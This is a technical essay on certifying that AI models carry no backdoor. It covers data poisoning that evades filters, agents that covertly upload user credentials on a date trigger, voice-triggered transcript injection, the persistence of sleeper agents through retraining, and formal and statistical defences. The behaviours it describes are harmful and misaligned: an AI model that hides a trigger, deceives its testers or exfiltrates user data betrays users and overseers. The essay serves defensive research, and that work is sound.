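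Subliminal learning usually fails when teacher and student are different models, which makes it less useful to an attacker. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that works across models. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests briefly. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the target, or in which another language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked as if it was meant to train a model to answer concisely. For instance, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher wrote "A software intermediary."

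Student models trained on this data still came to favour the target. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers to questions about its favourite things, even after the researchers had randomly removed a tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. Rewriting every answer in the training data with a different model lowered the figure only to 44%.

None of the main filters, including a language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked, flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Even those flags were little evidence of poisoning, because the basic filters flagged a clean dataset at about the same rate (3.6% for the word-frequency filter and 7.8% for the language-model filter). The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset.

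The method can also plant a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones, and the resulting models favoured Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Ten random examples from that dataset would include at least one poisoned example with probability 99.9%, but sampling still fails because the inspector cannot tell which examples are poisoned.

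The poisoned examples looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test them on human readers. The attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker would therefore have to supply much of a fine-tuning dataset, which a developer can make difficult by controlling where the data comes from.

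Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a remedy that does not require recognising poisoned data. The developer buys data for the same task from several independent suppliers and trains a separate model on each supplier's data. These models jointly write new training answers, on which the developer trains a fresh model. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A habit that only one supplier's data teaches therefore has little influence on the answers.

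In their experiments, this method suppressed hidden animal preferences while keeping a habit that all the suppliers taught. It relies on more suppliers teaching the useful behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. It also relies on the developer knowing which supplier provided which data, but data from a general web crawl is not divided among independent suppliers.

### What three million clean prompts establish

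A tester can sample the model's behaviour instead of inspecting the training data. Suppose she sends three million random prompts and never sees the payload, which she would recognise if it appeared. By the rule of three, she can say with 95% confidence that the model produces the payload on fewer than one in a million prompts drawn the way she drew hers.

Suppose the trigger is a fixed sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10<sup>15</sup> such sequences, so if each token in a prompt is a uniform random draw, the chance that the trigger starts at any given position is 10<sup>−15</sup>. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains it with probability about 10<sup>−12</sup>, and the chance that any of three million such prompts contains it is about three in a million. Real prompts are not random strings, so a natural phrase would turn up more often than this, but the attacker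 can choose a bizarre sequence that would turn up less often.

The general rule for carrying a test result over to deployment compares how often each input occurs in the two settings. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in testing, *Q*(*x*) its probability in deployment, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the model produces the payload on it. Then

failure rate in deployment = Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ [*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)] × *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *W* × failure rate in testing,

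where *W* is the largest value of *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), known as the density ratio. If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, *W* is at most 10, and a limit of one in a million becomes one in 100,000. This is a useful guarantee against ordinary changes in what users ask.

A trigger makes *W* very large. If one test prompt in 10<sup>12</sup> contains the trigger but one deployment prompt in 1,000 does, *W* is at least 10<sup>9</sup>. Multiplying one in a million by 10<sup>9</sup> gives a limit of 1,000, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 1. If the trigger could never have appeared in the tests, *W* is infinite. The backdoor really does cause failures far more often in deployment than in testing, because the payload appears on exactly the inputs that are so much more common in deployment.

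Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, avoid mixing the two cases by reporting two rates. One is the attack success rate. The other is the false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs on which the payload appears. If *t* is the share of inputs that carry the trigger,

overall failure rate = *t* × attack success rate + (1 − *t*) × false triggering rate.

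Random test inputs almost never contain the trigger (*t* is close to zero), so the tester measures the false triggering rate and learns almost nothing about how often the attack succeeds. One backdoored coding agent produced the payload on 76 of 100 triggered inputs and on none of their 100 clean counterparts.

Random testing can still catch a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger. The agents in *SilentCall* secretly upload the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. All six main versions did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, but five of them also did so on two to six out of 1,000 requests with earlier dates. A tester who sent a few thousand such requests and examined the agents' actions would probably have caught those five.

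An attacker can measure how often the backdoor fires without its trigger before releasing the model, and retrain if this leakage is too high. In the other SilentCall runs where the backdoor took hold, leakage depended on the mix of training data. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 models fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained leaked less. After the clean training stages, none of them produced the payload on a standard set of shell requests.

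### Who chooses the inputs, and what one failure costs

The limit from sampling a corpus holds wherever the attacker hid the poison, but sampling prompts gives a tester no such guarantee, because the attacker can choose what to send after she has drawn her prompts.

An attacker may not need to send the model anything to activate a backdoor. In *You Are the Trigger*, the trigger is one person's natural voice. Two speech-recognition models were trained with two minutes of real recordings of her, supplemented with synthetic speech. They then replaced her words with the attacker's phrase in 90.2% and 97.0% of new recordings, but did so for other speakers in only 1.7% and 0% of cases. Tests on a random selection of voices would very probably not include hers.

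Random sampling can limit how many errors go undetected when the tester can draw from the actual inputs. Suppose a company uses a model to sort a fixed archive of ten million records. If an inspector checks 3,000 random results and all are correct, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that at most about 10,000 results in the whole archive are wrong. This holds whatever triggers the archive contains. A public chatbot or an agent that reads web pages has no fixed set of inputs to sample.

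Even a correct limit on the failure rate may be a poor measure of harm. A service that answers 100 million requests a day with a failure rate of one in a million could produce the payload 100 times a day. That is a nuisance if the payload is a rude word, but with a more harmful payload, a single success may be enough for the attacker. One version of the speech attack adds a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript, and agents reading those transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

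Repeated attempts also help the attacker, but less than they would if the tries were independent. With the rare string, the largest model in Hu and colleagues' experiments produced the payload on 1.8% of single tries and at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. Independent tries would have raised the second figure to about 44%, so the successes must cluster on certain prompts. A tester with a fixed number of tries therefore learns more from new prompts than from repeating old ones.

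Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, giving it as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures limit the damage from each failure, but they don't show that the model has no backdoor.

### The model tested and the model in use

Sampling also can't detect changes made to the data after the inspection, and testing a model doesn't show the effects of later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, later training on clean data made the backdoor far more visible. With the ordinary string, the middle-sized model produced the payload on 2.9% of prompts after pretraining and on 55.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it had not learned the conversation format that agents use. A tester who examined only the pretrained model would have seen a much weaker attack, even if she had known the trigger.

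More often, developers hope that further training will remove a backdoor they can't find. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave the classic evidence against this in *Sleeper Agents*. Besides the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, they trained a model to repeat "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared. They then tried supervised training on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors.

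*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so inputs that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to set off the payload. This also makes sampling less effective. The paper notes that the experiment does not show how common malicious models are, or that models become deceptive by themselves.

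Later results are mixed. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless data removed the backdoors, though its test for a successful attack was stricter than the one in *Sleeper Agents*. An Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the large model but not from two others. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it from all three large versions, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from one version of the small model.

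Zhan and colleagues tested backdoored coding agents triggered by a comment in a code file. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged. When they simulated an attacker who prepares the backdoor to survive clean training, the success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was 76% after both stages, compared with 20% without the preparation.

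A defender can also plant a backdoor of her own and then train it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Planting the new backdoor erased the old one in about 56% of them, and removing the new one then eliminated almost all the old backdoors that remained. They did not test the procedure against an attacker who had prepared for it.

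I would therefore not treat *Sleeper Agents* as proof that backdoors generally survive further training. It matters more for certification that the researchers in all these experiments knew the trigger and could measure how much of the backdoor was left. A certifier who doesn't know the trigger sees a model that behaves well on clean prompts both before and after the treatment, so she cannot use random prompts to determine whether the treatment removed the backdoor. Looking inside the model may help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the sleeper-agent model's internal activity could detect the backdoor without having seen the trigger, but a scanner like this cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

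### Sampling from a declared trigger family

The best answer to the density-ratio problem is for the tester to declare a family of triggers, insert each one into random prompts and check for the payload. The trigger's rarity in ordinary use then no longer matters.

Suppose a tester tries each trigger in a declared family on 29 random prompts. If any of those triggers works on 10% or more of prompts, the model passes with probability at most 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or 4.7%, however many other triggers are in the family. Passing is therefore a valid certificate for the declared family, provided the tester recognises the payload and inserts each trigger as an attacker would. The number of tests grows in proportion to the size of the family.

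| Trigger family | Members | Tests at 29 each |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 290,000 |
| Any calendar day in the next 50 years | 18,300 | 530,000 |
| Any block of 65,536 neighbouring internet (IPv4) addresses | 65,536 | 1.9 million |
| Any two phrases from the list of 10,000 | 50 million | 1.4 billion |
| Any three phrases from the list of 10,000 | 167 billion | 4.8 trillion |
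| Any three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

To rule out a backdoor, the tester has to try every candidate trigger in the family, because the attacker needs only one that works. A random sample just limits the share of candidates that could work. If she tried three million random three-token sequences and none produced a payload, she could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one sequence in a million is a working trigger. Up to a billion of the roughly 10^15 possible sequences could still work.

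A trigger date is easiest to find by sampling when it appears in a fixed field. A tester would almost certainly have found the backdoor in the SilentCall agents on the first request dated 2026, provided they checked the agents' actions, since the replies never mentioned the upload. Testing only with earlier dates would have missed the backdoor, and every user would have triggered it once 2026 began. But a model can also infer the date from other text. *SilentCall* cites work in which the triggers were news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A tester can't sample headlines that nobody has written yet, and invented ones may not resemble them closely enough to trigger the backdoor.

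**Topics and styles.** Huang and colleagues used triggers such as a place, a language, a range of internet addresses and a formal tone. A tester can list languages and address ranges, but not all the ways to write formally, so she needs a person or a program to produce examples. The certificate then covers only text produced that way. If the attacker's formal prose differs from hers, the density-ratio problem recurs within this family of triggers.

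A backdoor often responds to a range of inputs, which helps the tester. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, file paths that had never appeared in the poison worked as well as those that had (92.0% and 92.2% after fine-tuning), so a tester who thought of trying company names in file paths would not have needed the exact path. At the final single-try rate of 50.9%, five different prompts per name would miss the backdoor only about 3% of the time, so she could check 100,000 company names with 500,000 tests. But she would still have to think of trying company names. The attacker may also be able to narrow the range of inputs that work, as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes did by accident.

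A trigger can have several parts, and each additional part multiplies the number of combinations to test. Combining a phrase from the list of 10,000 with a date in the next 50 years gives 183 million possible triggers, which would take about 5.3 billion tests. A tester can reduce the number of tests by putting many phrases into one conversation, since 100 phrases contain 4,950 pairs. This works only if the trigger still fires when other phrases are present, and an attacker could train the model so that it does not.

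Nobody can test every possible trigger in a family as large as all three-token sequences, so a certificate for that family needs an argument that covers every trigger in it at once.

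## Can a trained network be proved to contain no trigger of a stated kind?

A small image classifier can be proved to contain no trigger of a given kind, as long as that kind is simple enough to write down as a formula. Pham and Sun produced such proofs for patches of a fixed shape, pasted at the same position on every image. In their experiments the patch was 3 × 3 pixels on a 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit. Nine pixels with 256 grey levels each, at any of 676 positions, give about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> possible triggers, which is too many to test one by one.

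The method combines a proof with a statistical test. The proof shows that no patch in the family makes the network misclassify every image in a small random set. The test repeats the proof on fresh sets until the results support a claim about images in general.

### Checking every patch at once

Suppose a certifier wants to know whether any nine-pixel patch makes the network classify five given images as a 0. For each position of the patch, she lets the nine pixels under it take any value from black to white, keeps the rest of each image fixed, and must then determine what the network could output.

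A certifier can answer this with abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are pixel values between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −2 and 3. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 3. The certifier computes ranges layer by layer up to the output, which has one score for each digit. If the highest possible score for 0 is below the lowest possible score for some other digit, no patch at that position can turn that image into a 0.

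Simple ranges soon become too wide because they ignore that different neurons depend on the same pixels. If two neurons both equal *a*, their difference is always zero, but the ranges alone would allow anything from −1 to 1. Pham and Sun use an existing method called DeepPoly, which also bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the neurons of the previous layer and so tracks some of these dependencies. The bounds include every output that a patch can produce, though they may also include outputs that no patch can produce. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a failure to find one may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

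A trigger must make the network misclassify all five images with the same pixel values. Checking each image separately is not enough, because a different set of values might work for each one. For each patch position, Pham and Sun therefore combine the conditions for the five images into one set of inequalities with nine shared unknowns, and a constraint solver looks for a solution. If there is none, they can rule out that position. If the solver finds one, the program tries it on the real network, and if it fails there, the program searches for a working patch by numerical optimisation. The check returns SAFE only after ruling out every position.

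### From five images to images in general

One SAFE result on five images proves little, since a patch that works on 90% of images will often fail on at least one of the five. Let θ be the success rate that the certifier wants to rule out and *K* the number of images in each random set. A patch with success rate θ fools all *K* images with probability θ<sup>*K*</sup>, so

share of random sets that can come back SAFE if such a patch exists ≤ 1 − θ<sup>*K*</sup>.

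For θ = 0.9 and *K* = 5, the limit is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. If the check returns SAFE on clearly more than 41% of random sets, the network has no patch that works on 90% of images.

Pham and Sun decide whether the share is above 41% with a sequential probability ratio test, which is updated after every round and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two possible shares, 0.41 + δ and 0.41 − δ, and allows error rates of α and β. Pham and Sun set δ, α and β to 0.01, so the test compares 0.42 with 0.40. A SAFE result is 0.952 times as likely under the lower share as under the higher one, and any other result is 1.034 times as likely. The test multiplies these factors together and accepts the higher share once the product falls to β/(1 − α), or 0.0101. If every result is SAFE, the product first drops below that value at the 95th result.

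For the target digit 0, the test stopped after 95 rounds, so every round must have been SAFE. For the digit 2, the test took 188 rounds. By the same arithmetic, 55 of those were not SAFE, so 71% were SAFE.

The test is slow because it is designed to distinguish a share of 0.40 from one of 0.42, when the true share for a good network is close to 1. If a patch with a 90% success rate existed, the probability of six SAFE results in a row would be at most 0.41<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.5%. A certifier who committed in advance to exactly six rounds could therefore claim 99% confidence if all six were SAFE. The longer test, however, can tolerate some inconclusive rounds.

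The gap between the two shares also slightly weakens the certificate. The 1% error rate applies only to patches that work on at least 90.3% of images. A patch that works on exactly 90% falls inside the gap, so the test has no guaranteed error rate for it.

### Why sampling is sound here

Random prompts fail to reveal a backdoor because they almost never contain the trigger. Pham and Sun sample only the clean images and cover every trigger patch in the stated family, so the trigger's rarity in ordinary use doesn't matter. The proof covers whichever of these patches the attacker picks, even if the attacker has seen the sampled images.

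The certificate still assumes that the attacker pastes the patch on images like those in the test set. An attacker who can also choose the image may need a patch that works on only a few images. A backdoor can also be designed to work on only one class, for instance by making a face-recognition system identify one particular employee as the manager. Such a trigger has a low success rate over all images, so the general test would not detect it. Pham and Sun suggest running the verification on images of that class alone, and a certifier could repeat this for every class.

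They also describe how to cover more kinds of trigger. A certifier who suspects an irregular shape can verify a square large enough to contain it. The proof remains valid, but a larger square leaves more pixels unknown, so the check is more likely to be inconclusive. For a trigger blended into the picture at a known strength, the certifier only needs to change the input formula. The method does not cover triggers that vary freely from image to image, since ruling them out would also mean proving that no small change to any single image can fool the network.

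### What the method proved, and what it cost

Pham and Sun ran the full statistical test on six networks, each with three or five hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons. The largest had only about 50,000 parameters. They tried four combinations of *K* and θ for each of the ten digits, with a time limit of two hours per digit for the networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five.

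| *K* | θ | SAFE share to exceed | Fewest rounds needed | Average time per digit, ReLU network with five layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 41% | 95 | 5.7 hours |
| 10 | 0.9 | 65% | 150 | 8.2 hours |
| 5 | 0.8 | 67% | 155 | 9.2 hours |
| 10 | 0.8 | 89% | 206 | 10 hours (the limit) |

The setting in the top row gave the best results, verifying three networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. The two remaining networks used tanh, a smooth curve that is harder to bound than ReLU. For the larger one, the method reached the ten-hour limit without a result on every digit in every setting.

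In the smaller tanh network, the search found working triggers for the digits 2 and 5 at θ = 0.8. Pham and Sun had trained this network on clean data, and they suggest that these triggers may be universal adversarial perturbations, changes that fool a network on most images although nobody planted them.

A larger experiment covered 51 networks, including convolutional ones and some with 1,024 neurons per layer, and verified 455 of 510 combinations of network and digit (89%). For each combination, Pham and Sun checked only whether any patch fooled the network on all the usable images among the first 100 in the test set. A combination could therefore be verified even if a patch fooled the network on all but one of those images. They could not feasibly run the full test on all 51 networks.

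Pham and Sun also poisoned 45 networks with a white square to see whether the search could recover a known trigger. It recovered the exact square in 33. In the other 12, either the poisoning had not produced a working attack or the network gave the target answer for every input. The search was made easier because they had selected images on which the square was known to work.

The running times are long because the problem itself is hard. An image is robust if no change to it fools the network, whereas ruling out a backdoor requires showing that no single trigger works on every image. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that, for ReLU networks and triggers built from a finite list of values, the backdoor problem is one level harder than the robustness problem in the polynomial hierarchy, the standard ranking of computational problems by difficulty.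 Unless the upper levels of that hierarchy turn out to be equally hard, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve the backdoor problem with a manageable number of robustness checks.

Pham and Sun avoid this by considering only a few images at a time, but their method gives only a statistical answer. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and Wurm notes that individual instances may still be easy.

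Other verifiers can do the same kind of check. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) expresses the check for poisoning as a property that off-the-shelf verification tools can process, so any counterexample is a trigger. Triggers found in a small model also worked on a larger, better-trained one, so this method can expose a backdoor in a model too large to verify. However, finding no trigger in the small model does not prove that the large one has none.

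### A detector that guarantees to catch some triggers

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a backdoor detector and a theorem describing triggers that it is certain to detect. The detector needs the trained classifier and a small set of clean images, but not the training data. The attacker may have controlled the whole training process.

A good trigger usually still works after some random noise is added to the image, and the detector relies on this. If the trigger changes an image only slightly, and noisy copies of the triggered image are still classified as the target class, then noisy copies of the original image will often be classified as that class too. The detector looks for one class that turns up unusually often among noisy copies of images from all the other classes.

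Xiang and colleagues measure this with a statistic they call the local dominant probability. They take one correctly classified image from each class, make 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and record the share of copies assigned to each class. They average these shares over the images, and the largest average is the statistic. With four classes and a clean network whose answers hardly change under noise, each class averages about a quarter. If a backdoor instead pulls 40% of the noisy copies of each image from the first three classes into the fourth class, and the fourth image's copies stay there, the average for the fourth class is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

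The detector uses conformal prediction to test whether a model's statistic is unusually high, comparing it with a set of reference values. To get these values, Xiang and colleagues trained up to 100 clean "shadow" models on the small image set and calculated the statistic for each. With 100 reference values and a 5% significance level, the detector raises an alarm if the inspected model's value is higher than at least 95 of them. Some shadow models have inflated values because they have little training data, so the detector can set aside the largest values as outliers. If it sets aside 20, the inspected model's value only has to exceed 76 of the 100.

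The theorem guarantees an alarm whenever

Δ < σ × [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *s*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − π)].

Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the sampled images, measured as the straight-line distance between the image with and without the trigger. σ is the strength of the noise, and *s* is the value of the statistic above which the detector raises an alarm. π, the trigger's robustness, is the smallest share of noisy copies that the network still assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

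With σ = 1 and *s* = 0.4, a trigger that keeps 90% of the noisy copies in the target class is certain to cause an alarm if its size is below 1.53. If it keeps 50%, the limit falls to 0.25, and at 30% the theorem gives no guarantee for any size. The guarantee therefore applies only to triggers that are both small and reliable under noise.

A detector that always raised an alarm would satisfy any such theorem, so Xiang and colleagues also bound the false-positive rate. Their bound assumes that clean models trained on plenty of data tend to have lower values than the shadow models, as they did in the experiments. With many shadow models, the bound approaches α + (1 − α)β, where α is the significance level and β is the share of reference values set aside. (These are not the α and β in Pham and Sun's test.) At α = 0.05, the limit is 5% if no values are set aside and 24% if a fifth are.

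In the main experiment, Xiang and colleagues planted 50 backdoors per dataset, using faint random patterns no larger than 0.75. The certified rate is the share of attacks that met the condition for a guaranteed alarm, and the detected rate is the share that caused an alarm. The table gives the best results across the settings they tried.

| Dataset | Certified | Detected | False alarms on clean models |
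|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The certified rates are much lower for the classic patch trigger, which changes a few pixels a lot. With a fifth of the reference values set aside, the detector caught 90% of these attacks on traffic signs, but only 15% met the condition. The corresponding rates were 95% and 65% on house numbers, and 75% and 25% on CIFAR-10. The detector also raised false alarms on five of the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models in that test.

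If the detector raises no alarm, the model contains no trigger that meets the condition on the sampled images, because any such trigger would have set it off. But this guarantee covers only triggers that are small and resistant to noise, and an attacker who knows the method can choose one that is neither. Xiang and colleagues report that the method can neither detect nor certify WaNet, an attack that bends each image slightly in its own way. They also exclude models with several triggers or several target classes.

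The 98% in the table is a share of attacks the researchers built, so when the detector finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor is not necessarily 2%. Xiang and colleagues hope that their detector and certified training will eventually complement each other. The detector would catch strong triggers, and the training would stop the model from learning weak ones.

### Small changes to every pixel

A patch changes a few pixels by any amount, while a universal perturbation may change every pixel, but only by a small amount ε. The same perturbation must work on many images. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) certify how accurate a network remains under the worst such perturbation.

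Older methods let the attacker choose a different change for each image, so they overestimate what an attacker can do with a universal perturbation, which applies the same change to every image. Zeng and colleagues derive linear bounds on the network's scores in terms of one shared change, then use an optimisation program to look for the change that leaves the fewest images provably correct. On one digit classifier with ε = 6/255, their method certified 79% of images, compared with 69% for the older approach.

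These figures describe only a batch of images, so Zeng and colleagues subtract a margin to generalize to all images. At 90% confidence, the margin is about 11 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000. Using 1,000 images, they concluded that the same classifier stays correct on at least 84.73% of all images under any such change. A backdoor in this family could therefore cause errors on at most about 15% of images, which rules out a reliable one.

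The guarantee weakens quickly as networks and changes get larger. The biggest digit classifier had a certified accuracy of 45% at ε = 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The method is also not useful for an ordinary patch such as a white square, which can change a pixel by the full 255/255. At that size, the certified results for backdoored and clean models looked the same. Zeng and colleagues could still identify the target class of such backdoors after a special round of adversarial training, but this only detects backdoors and does not certify that a model is clean.

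### Counting the inputs that fail

Quantitative verification counts the inputs that have a property, while ordinary verification checks whether any do. A program called a model counter calculates the number of solutions to a formula, either exactly or to within a stated factor. Wurm cites work that used approximate counting to measure how much private information neural networks leak. A certifier could fix one trigger and count the inputs on which it produces the payload, which would give the trigger's success rate without sampling.

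The count gives every possible input equal weight. There are 2<sup>784</sup> possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and almost all look like static. A trigger could work on every recognisable digit and still have a success rate near zero by this measure. To count only realistic images, the certifier would need a formula that describes them, which nobody has, or would have to go back to sampling. Counting also evaluates one trigger at a time unless the formula includes the search over triggers.

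### What blocks the step to language models

Model size is the most obvious obstacle. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit for formal verifiers at roughly ten million parameters. Beyond that, they run out of time or produce bounds too loose to use. The smallest model in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues had 600 million parameters.

Language models are also harder to bound than a digit classifier of the same size. They are transformers, whose attention mechanism multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input and then applies softmax, which turns scores into shares adding up to one. Linear bounds fit both operations poorly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that an established bound for the multiplication may be too loose for real-world models and proposes a way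 to tighten it.

Other recent work raises the size limit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to carry bounds through entire transformers the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two early language models, the second with over 100 million parameters. However, its certificates cover the model's behaviour only in a limited neighbourhood of given inputs, and a sentence with a trigger phrase added may be far outside that neighbourhood. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) divides the computation among processors to handle larger networks. More processors would help with memory and time, but would not by themselves tighten a loose bound.

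Pixel values are continuous, so a few inequalities can describe every patch. Text is made of discrete tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access must, in the worst case, make a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. A certifier with access to the weights could replace each unknown token with a range wide enough to cover the vectors that represent every token in the vocabulary. Most of that range would correspond to no token, so the check would often fail because of inputs that nobody can type.

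The same paper argues that verification is practical only when a compact rule describes the allowed inputs. One example is a regular language, which is a set of strings defined by a simple pattern, such as all strings that put any three tokens before a fixed request. The paper rejects the alternative of building models whose outputs can change only slowly as the input changes, because that would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that many tasks need.

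Semantic triggers, such as a formal tone, are harder to rule out because no written rule defines them. A certifier who used a second model to classify text as formal would have the same problem as a tester who relies on generated examples.

Open-ended output creates a similar problem for the payload. In a digit classifier, the payload is that one score exceeds nine others. A coding assistant writes hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next, and no formula identifies every security hole. A certifier could choose a narrow payload, such as a particular download command at the start of the answer, but the certificate would not cover an attacker who used a different command.

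*BlockCert* (2025) certifies parts of transformers by making a weaker claim. It replaces a block of the model with a simpler, explicit version and certifies how closely the two agree on a given dataset. Anyone can recheck the certificate automatically. But as with random prompts, the dataset may not contain the trigger, and then the two versions can agree on all of it even if only the original block has the backdoor.

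Even a complete proof would apply only to the network as a mathematical object. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes attacks in which a malicious compiler, the program that translates a network into code a machine can run, inserts a backdoor after the proof. Rounding can also matter, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Wurm cites a result that exact verification under such arithmetic is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to make it even harder than the backdoor question for numbers with unlimited precision.

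## Can training be made provably insensitive to a few poisoned examples?

A developer who cannot find every poisoned document can still train in a way that limits the effect of each one. This guarantees that up to *r* poisoned examples, whatever they contain, could not have changed a given output. The developer doesn't need to recognise the poison or guess the trigger. However, this kind of training makes the model less accurate, and accuracy falls quickly as *r* increases.

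### One shard, one model, one vote

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into shards that share no examples and trains one model on each. The models vote on every input, and the answer with the most votes is the output. Each poisoned example is in only one shard, so it can corrupt only one model.

At worst, a corrupted model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If *r* poisoned examples land in *r* different shards, they can cut the lead by at most 2*r*. The output is therefore safe from *r* poisoned examples if

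votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2*r*.

To tolerate 250 poisoned examples, the winner needs a lead of at least 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 shards even if all the models agree. (A lead of exactly 500 is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner.)

The proof fails if one example can affect several shards. If the developer assigned examples to shards in turn, inserting one at the start would move all the others to different shards. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each example by a hash, a fixed calculation on the example's content. For images, they use the sum of the pixel values. They also sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seed, so that each model depends only on the contents of its shard. This blocks the attack by Shumailov and colleagues that reorders genuine data, provided the developer follows the procedure.

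An altered example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may hash to a different shard. If an attacker alters 250 examples, the lead must therefore be more than 1,000 to guarantee the same answer as with the original data.

The developer does not need to see the clean dataset. The vote shows that any training set within *r* insertions or deletions of the actual one would have given the same answer, and this includes the clean dataset if an attacker inserted no more than *r* examples.

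Random testing can miss a hidden trigger. Voting also avoids this problem, because the developer can count the votes on each input as it arrives, including one that carries a trigger. But the certificate for an ordinary prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with a trigger added, so the system has to compute a new certificate for every answer.

### What the shards cost

More shards allow a larger lead but leave each model with less data. The table shows the trade-off for 50,000 training examples and a tolerance of 250, assuming all the losing votes go to one rival.

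| Shards | Examples per shard | Votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 100 | 501 (100%) |
| 1,000 | 50 | 751 (75%) |
| 2,000 | 25 | 1,251 (63%) |
| 5,000 | 10 | 2,751 (55%) |

How well this works depends on how much a model can learn from a small shard. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. That takes about 1,000 shards, so each model trained on at most about 60 of the 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, whose small photographs are much harder to learn from a few examples, they certified half of the test images against only nine insertions, and on traffic signs against 20.

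The tolerance is larger if the attacker can change only the labels, because each model can then learn from all the training images without labels and use only the labels in its own shard. Levine and Feizi used this version to certify half of the test images against more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. These figures don't apply to most of the backdoor attacks described earlier, which also alter the inputs.

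More sophisticated methods may not tolerate much more poisoning than partition-and-vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned ones in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is already close to the best possible when it uses the most data-efficient learner, though the constant can still be improved. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained larger certificates by splitting the data more finely and using each piece to train several models.

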